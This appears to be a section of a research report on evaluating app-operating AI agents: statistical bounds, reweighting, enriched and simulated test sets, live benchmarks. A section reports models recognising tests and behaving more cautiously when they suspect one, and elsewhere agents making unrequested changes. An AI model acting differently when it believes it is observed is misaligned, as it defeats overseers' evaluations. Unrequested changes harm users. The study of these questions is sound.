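Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on any of the consequential traces in a test. That doesn't mean its failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

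p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test set | Consequential cases | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| MoTIF sample | 9 | About 28% |
| AndroidControl sample | 58 | About 5% |
| Elicited traces | 153 | About 2% |

An agent with a perfect record on the MoTIF sample could therefore still mishandle more than a quarter of consequential actions. Only nine of the sample's 484 usable traces provide information about this failure rate. An agent that failed on all nine but handled the rest correctly would still succeed on 98.1% of the sample.

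A single failure among the 58 AndroidControl cases would raise the upper bound from about 5% to 8%. The bound is also higher for narrower questions, because fewer cases apply. Only 50 of the elicited traces have significant impact, so even with no failures on those, the upper bound would be about 6%.

A tester needs 299 consequential actions without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of them. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 3,800 traces at AndroidControl's rate and about 16,000 at MoTIF's, which is more than MoTIF contains. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 consequential actions without a failure, and no human-made collection discussed so far has that many consequential actions with verified impact levels.

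These numbers are also valid only if the traces are independent, and the elicited traces probably aren't. Fifteen people recorded them, and several may come from the same app. An agent that handles an app's confirmation screen once can probably handle it again, so the second trace adds less evidence than the first. If each participant recorded about ten consequential traces, and traces from the same person had a correlation of 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), a standard correction would reduce the 153 cases to the equivalent of about 54. The upper bound would then rise from 2% to over 5%. Any positive correlation would raise the bound.

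Beno's main test has 1,108 actions, but they come from only 44 scenarios. Because actions in the same scenario are related, he resampled whole scenarios rather than single actions. For Jev 1.14, the estimated reduction in interruptions was 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 40.8. Treating every action as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

### Converting a score to another mix

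A tester who knows the score in each category can reweight the scores to fit a different mix, such as a user's own tasks. Suppose a test has 100 messaging tasks and 100 payment tasks, and an agent completes 90 of the first and 60 of the second. Its score on the test is 75%. For a user whose tasks are 95% messaging and 5% payments, the estimate is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

Reweighting corrects for the equal split, so the split doesn't distort the overall figure of 88.5%. The split also gave the tester a reasonably precise figure for payments, 60%, which the overall figure would hide. The 60% is more relevant to a user who cares mainly about payments.

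Reweighting works much less well in the other direction. If a test has 190 messaging tasks and only ten payments, and the agent completes six of the payments, the estimate for payments is again 60%, but its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%. For a user who divides their tasks equally between the two, reweighting gives those ten payments half the weight, which magnifies the effect of chance in their results. The estimated overall score could then be anywhere from 58% to 89%, even if the messaging score is exactly right.

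A category missing from the test has no score to reweight. If 85% of the user's tasks are messaging, 5% are payments and 10% involve smart-home devices that the test lacks, the first two categories contribute 79.5 percentage points. The last could contribute from zero to ten, so the overall score must be between 79.5% and 89.5%. That range may be narrow enough for someone who wants to know how often the agent will be useful, but it gives no information about whether the agent will leave the front door unlocked.

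Reweighting also assumes that cases within a category are equally difficult in the test and in use. Suppose the agent completes 75% of payments to people already on the user's list and 45% of payments to new recipients. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the payment score is 60%. If 80% of the user's payments go to new recipients, the agent would complete only 51% of them, and reweighting by the overall share of payments doesn't correct the error. Splitting payments into two categories would correct it, but each category would have fewer cases, so the intervals would be wide again. Spectrum bias is the same problem, where the hidden difference is how obvious the cases are.

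Testers can't reweight a result published only as a single number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on proportions of yes-or-no outcomes as their main or only measure. Such a proportion is enough if the paper also reports it for each category, with the number of cases. The target shares are harder to obtain because available logs of real use leave out many consequential activities.

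### When is an enriched test set worth building?

The main argument for an enriched set is efficiency. At MoTIF's rate, annotators would have to label about 16,000 ordinary traces to find 299 consequential ones, while the participant study produced 153 from 250 recordings. An enriched set also makes it easier to compare two agents on rare failures, because both can attempt the same few hundred risky tasks. A random sample might contain too few such tasks to show a difference.

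But an enriched set can't show how common risky actions are in ordinary use, and its harmless cases may not be typical. A tester therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary use to estimate this base rate and the detector's false-alarm rate. Together, the two sets can provide the inputs for the precision formula, though the risky cases in the enriched set may still differ from those in ordinary use.

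Sampling in two stages could address both problems. Suppose researchers have 10,000 ordinary traces and a screening program that flags 500 as possibly risky. Annotators label all 500 and find 300 risky ones. They also label a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged traces and find five. Each of these unflagged traces represents 19 in the collection, so the estimated number of risky traces is 300 + 5 × 19 = 395, or about 4% of the 10,000. The researchers have labelled only 1,000 traces, 305 of them risky, and they know how to weight each one.

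The five risky traces that the screening program missed are especially valuable because they are probably less obvious than the other 300. They are also the weak point of the estimate, because finding five in 500 means the true number among the unflagged traces could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 220. Labelling more unflagged traces would narrow this range but reduce the savings.

Matched pairs, like those in MobileRisk, help show whether a detector has learned to flag topics instead of risks. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) built a test that pairs each of 210 unsafe phone traces with a harmless one in which the user has authorised the same operations. Because the pairs are deliberately difficult, the false-alarm rate on them may be higher than in ordinary use. The rate should therefore be checked against ordinary traces before it goes into the precision formula.

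An enriched set also needs labels that separate an unsafe action from the steps leading up to it. The *MobileGrail* paper argues that existing labels often mix the two, and that a guardrail trained on them may learn to treat merely opening an app as unsafe. Its test therefore marks both the action that commits the violation and the earlier period in which stepping in is justified. Without special training, a small model intercepted 64.5% of the violations, but its rate of premature intervention was 58.6%. Training raised the interception rate to 76.2% and cut the premature intervention rate to 5.2%. The interception rate alone would show a gain of about 12 points but not the much larger drop in premature interventions.

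A detector can also label a whole trace correctly without identifying the risky steps. In *HINTBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 score of 80.34 out of 100 for deciding whether a trace was risky, but only 45.88 for locating the risky steps. When half the traces in a test are risky, a detector may get credit for flagging a risky trace even if it did so because of a harmless step. In use, it would need to stop the agent before the risky step.

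The most direct test of a guardrail is whether it reduces harmful outcomes when it supervises a running agent. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tried this with 45 desktop tasks to which they had added hazards. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview checking each action, the agent again completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had ended safely without the guardrail.

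## Do results from staged accounts and simulated apps hold in real use?

For everyday tasks, the results seem to hold fairly well. In the most direct comparison, an agent completed almost as many tasks on a real phone as on simulated copies of the same apps. But the comparison had to leave out some irreversible actions, so it provides the least evidence about tasks where mistakes would matter most.

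Results from staged accounts and simulated apps may not hold in real use, even if the mix of tasks is the same. A real app may show advertisements or change between visits. A test payment doesn't cost anyone money. An agent that recognises a test might also behave more carefully than it would for a customer.

### Tidy apps and live ones

Test designers have good reasons to prefer simple, uncluttered apps. *MobileAgentBench* (2024) took its ten apps from an open-source project, partly because they had simple interfaces and no advertisements or unnecessary permissions. Its results therefore don't show how well an agent deals with pop-ups.

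Running a test on live websites doesn't guarantee that it is realistic. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular test that uses live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%.

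Both tests use live sites, so the drop must have other causes. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and a language model generated many of its tasks. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google and looked for the answer in one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also relied on the agents' final answers, which sometimes contained invented claims.

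Online-Mind2Web also leaves out part of the real web, because Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous tasks and sites whose bot protection would block an agent. The 61.3% therefore applies to clear requests on sites that agents can access.

Later results show how much a live score depends on the software around the model. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models on the same benchmark, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% with an open-source browsing program, 18 points below what Xue and colleagues reported for Anthropic's own computer-use agent. Differences in judging and changes to the websites may have contributed to this gap. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

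Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAN-Bench*, measured the effect of advertisements more directly, though on recorded screens. They inserted one advertisement into each of 2,504 existing phone traces. The overall step accuracies of two small models fell by only 3.0 and 3.5 points, from 47% and 49% on the original traces, but the models were right on 17% and 22% of the steps with the advertisement. A wrong tap in a recording counts as only one wrong step, but on a real phone it could open another app or a page selling a subscription.

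The same researchers also recorded 100 tasks in 20 apps full of advertisements and pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every step right in 15.5% of these tasks, compared with 39.0% of the more complex ordinary tasks. The tasks with advertisements and pop-ups were also longer, averaging 12.7 steps instead of 8.2. If the risk of failure per step had stayed the same, the extra length would have lowered success from 39% to about 23%. Advertisements and differences between the apps could explain the remaining 8 points or so of the drop.

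A cleaner experiment would disturb one app and leave the rest of the test unchanged. *RealGUINoise* (2026) does this by modifying saved copies of websites and the source code of Android apps, then checking that each disturbance left the task possible. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) instead introduces four common kinds of noise at random while agents use real Chinese apps.

### How faithful are simulated apps?

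Recent simulators imitate commercial apps instead of using simple open-source ones. For *ScaleWoB*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 63 simulated phone apps. The benchmark's 120 tasks are based on requests collected from 86 people. Five agents averaged 69.4% on AndroidWorld but 27.9% on ScaleWoB, while people completed 92.1% of the ScaleWoB tasks.

Half of the ScaleWoB tasks need more than 20 steps, so this gap doesn't measure realism. The 27.9% figure also seems to count 46 tasks as failures for two small models, although the researchers didn't score those models on them. The other three agents averaged about 37%, so a large gap remains.

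Liu and colleagues checked whether ScaleWoB's simulated apps were a good guide to real ones by testing five agents on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps and judging the results by hand. The agents ranked in the same order as in the simulated apps. A random order would match only once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the order would also be the same if every agent did 30 points worse in real apps. A developer could use ScaleWoB to choose between agents of very different ability, but not to predict how often the chosen one will fail in real apps.

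*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also compared success rates. MobileGym is a simulated Android phone that runs in a web browser, and researchers can read, change and reset the entire contents of its 28 apps. Wu, Hao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in the simulator, then had the original and trained versions attempt 59 tasks on a real phone.

| Model | Success in the simulator | Success on the phone |
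|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| Gain | 42.8 points | 40.7 points |

About 95% of the gain carried over to the real apps, even though they differed in layout and content. This is better evidence than a matching order because it compares the same agent on equivalent tasks. But each phone result comes from a single attempt per task, so the 72.9% has a 95% interval of about 60% to 83%.

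The researchers also chose the tasks by their results in the simulator. Of 256 tasks, they set aside 189 that neither version could pass more than once in four attempts. They tried 15 of these on the phone, and both versions failed all 15. It is therefore unlikely that many of the excluded tasks would have succeeded on the phone, though a true success rate of up to about 18% would still fit this result. Selection may also have inflated the gain in the simulator, if the scores come from the same attempts that the researchers used to choose the tasks. In that case, more than 95% of the true gain may have carried over to the phone.

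The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, objects that such simulators still differ from real apps in their data and behaviour. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge much of this about the 17 simulated apps in *AppSim-Bench*. The apps leave out less common functions, live feeds, personalised recommendations, network delays and loading failures, and their invented data don't reflect the long histories of real users.

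Feng and colleagues consider these omissions largely separate from whether an agent can reach a required end state. That seems reasonable for playing a song or sending a short message. But if a hotel raises its price between the search and the checkout, an agent that can still reach the end state, a completed booking, has to decide whether the user would want the room at the new price. An agent tested in a simulator with fixed prices never has to make that decision.

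### Deleting and paying without consequences

The real-phone comparison began with 67 tasks, but Wu and colleagues dropped eight because they involved account states that couldn't be reproduced or operations that couldn't be reversed. The close match between simulator and phone therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions.

Those actions are easy to test in the simulator because researchers can restore the saved state after an agent transfers fake money, deactivates an account or deletes every message. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given seven payment tasks and seven other high-risk tasks, including large transfers and bulk deletions. It succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at the payment tasks and 71.4% of its attempts at the others. Smaller models built for operating apps succeeded in at most 10.7% of their attempts at the payment tasks.

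Wu and colleagues found no explicit refusals in these attempts and concluded that the models had no built-in caution about irreversible operations. Fourteen tasks are too few to establish that in general. Refusing would often be the wrong response anyway, since the user had asked for the transfer. A better test of caution would leave the recipient or the amount unclear and check whether the agent asked before paying.

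Resettable apps are good for finding unintended changes. MobileGym compares everything stored on the simulated phone before and after a run, and reports any change that the task didn't call for. A person reading screenshots could easily miss such a change, for example a message that the agent sent to someone else. Unintended changes occurred in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, depending on the model. Qwen3.6-Plus completed slightly fewer tasks than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (45.7% versus 52.0%), but made unintended changes about three times as often.

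The count doesn't show how serious the changes were, because changing a display setting and sending a private photo would each count once. Someone would still need to rate the changes for impact, which is practical with a simulator because it supplies a complete list of them.

Even a perfectly simulated payment leaves out how other people and businesses respond. In real life, the recipient may query the amount, a shop may cancel the order, or a bank may block the transfer as suspected fraud. Wu and colleagues say that MobileGym doesn't capture fraud checks or changes in a service's policies unless someone adds them to the simulation. A designer could add a simulated recipient who replies to messages, but the test results would then depend partly on how realistic that recipient was.

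Delayed effects are missing because the run ends before they appear. MobileGym gives agents at most 75 steps, and Feng and colleagues stop their runs after 50. An agent that accepts a free trial may pass the test, even though its user would discover the subscription a month later. Resetting the apps between tasks also removes any consequences that one task might have for the next, so an agent that files an invoice in the wrong folder never has to find it in a later task.

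Account history is easier to imitate, because researchers can fill an app with old orders and contacts. But a simulator's designers, like the participants who used unfamiliar accounts for Zhang and colleagues, don't know which old photo or message someone would hate to lose. They can test whether the agent deleted only the requested item, but they can't learn from an invented history whether a real owner would have regretted the request.

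### Recognising a test and acting differently

Simulated apps may also give an agent clues that nobody is depending on the result. Feng and colleagues showed seven people matched screens from real and simulated apps and asked them to pick the real one or say they couldn't decide.

| What people saw | Judgments | Undecided | Correct when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single screenshots | 510 | 46.3% | 81.0% |
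| Sequences of screens | 255 | 35.7% | 84.8% |

The researchers present this as evidence of high visual fidelity, and the many undecided answers support that claim. But people still identified the real app in about 44% of the comparisons with single screenshots and 55% of those with sequences, counting undecided answers as failures. They saw the real and simulated apps side by side, which an agent wouldn't, so these figures don't show how often an agent would notice that an app was simulated.

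Language models can pick up signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records resembling real use. Other researchers have since reported the same ability in openly released and proprietary models. One outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

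Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a score. Suppose an agent asks for approval before 95% of payments when it thinks it is in a test, and before 80% otherwise. It suspects a test in 60% of test runs and in 5% of real ones. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the test overstates how often the agent asks by

(60% − 5%) × (95% − 80%) = 8.25 percentage points

The test would give 89%, while users would see about 81%. If suspecting a test did not change how often the agent asked, the second bracket would be zero and the test would be accurate, even if the agent easily recognised it.

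Researchers therefore have to measure recognition and behaviour separately. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), named after Britain's AI Security Institute, uses two measures of recognition. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output. This count may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. This may overstate the problem, since the model may never make that distinction while working.

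Neither measure shows a change in behaviour. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough either, because the mentions may cluster in strange or dangerous tasks that would make any agent more careful. An experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested, while keeping the task fixed, gives better evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarises research in which Hua and colleagues intervened on a model's internal activity and shifted its answers towards those it gives in settings resembling deployment. This suggests that recognising a test sometimes affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much an agent's handling of payments would change.

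The AISI study also separates clues in the task from clues in the environment, using a collection of traces from deployed models for comparison. If a strange request makes an agent suspect a test, the same request should make it suspicious in real use. The study argues that such suspicion does little harm to a test whose tasks have the same distribution as those in deployment. An enriched test set deliberately has a different distribution, and an agent that meets ten suspicious transfers in a row has more reason to suspect a test than one that meets a single suspicious transfer among a thousand ordinary errands.

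An agent may behave differently in tests and real use without suspecting that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a system that relies too heavily on regular features of its tests from one that uses those features to pursue different objectives in different settings. An agent of the first kind might skip a confirmation in a real app because the button looks unfamiliar. The paper argues that behaviour within the test can't show which explanation is correct. Its argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common either is.

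In the MobileGym comparison, the model completed nearly the same share of tasks on a real phone as in the simulator, which suggests that the simulator didn't greatly change the model's ability. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulator changed the model's caution, because the researchers scored task completion and left out irreversible actions.

### Tests built from production data

A developer can avoid some artificial clues by starting from real customer requests. For a chat model, this could mean taking a stored conversation, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write a replacement. The new model's input then contains a real person's wording, including its omissions. Reviewers can check the replacement before any customer receives answers from the new model.

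Replaying a record works less well for an agent that operates apps, because once the agent acts differently from the record, there is no recorded next screen to show it. The developer must stop there or simulate the rest, which brings back the problems of a simulator. A replay can test whether an agent would ask before pressing "Pay", but not how it would respond if the bank rejected the payment.

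Privacy filters could also introduce new clues, because a conversation in which every name is a placeholder no longer looks like an ordinary request. Removing conversations that contain names would keep the rest natural but, like redacting phone logs, could lose many of the consequential requests.

*AlphaEval* (2026) builds its 94 tasks from the requirements of seven companies. The tasks keep features that many benchmarks remove, such as ambiguous specifications and several kinds of input. The best system averaged 64.41. The tasks are more realistic than invented chores because they reflect what the companies wanted from an agent. But seven companies are a small sample, and their requirements don't show what happened when an agent made a mistake with a customer's account.

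### Which kind of test to use

Simulated apps are the best choice for comparing many agents or repeating a dangerous action hundreds of times. Wu and colleagues ran all 256 MobileGym tasks on one server in about six minutes, and each simulated phone used roughly a tenth of the memory of an ordinary emulator. The runs expose no real accounts, and every agent starts from the same state. A developer who wants to know whether an agent deletes only the requested file should probably start with simulated apps.

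Live apps are better for finding failures that no designer thought to include, but they are more expensive and harder to repeat. The Online-Mind2Web evaluations listed in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost between $171 and $1,610 each, or about $0.60 to $5.40 per task. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web were no longer valid or had outdated reference traces. They plan to replace tasks as websites change, which keeps the test usable but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

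Judging success is harder on live apps as well, because researchers usually can't read a company's internal records. Wu and colleagues reviewed 118 attempts on the real phone and found that a model judge had misjudged 12. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this problem with a verifiable test on real closed-source apps. Live tests of consequential actions also need spending limits and people who have agreed to receive the messages. These precautions protect everyone involved but make the setting less like ordinary use.

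Production data are most useful for finding out what people ask for and which problems tests have missed. They also carry the greatest privacy risk, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis. A company could reduce the risk by publishing counts and rewritten tasks instead of conversations, but other researchers would then have to trust its account of what it left out.
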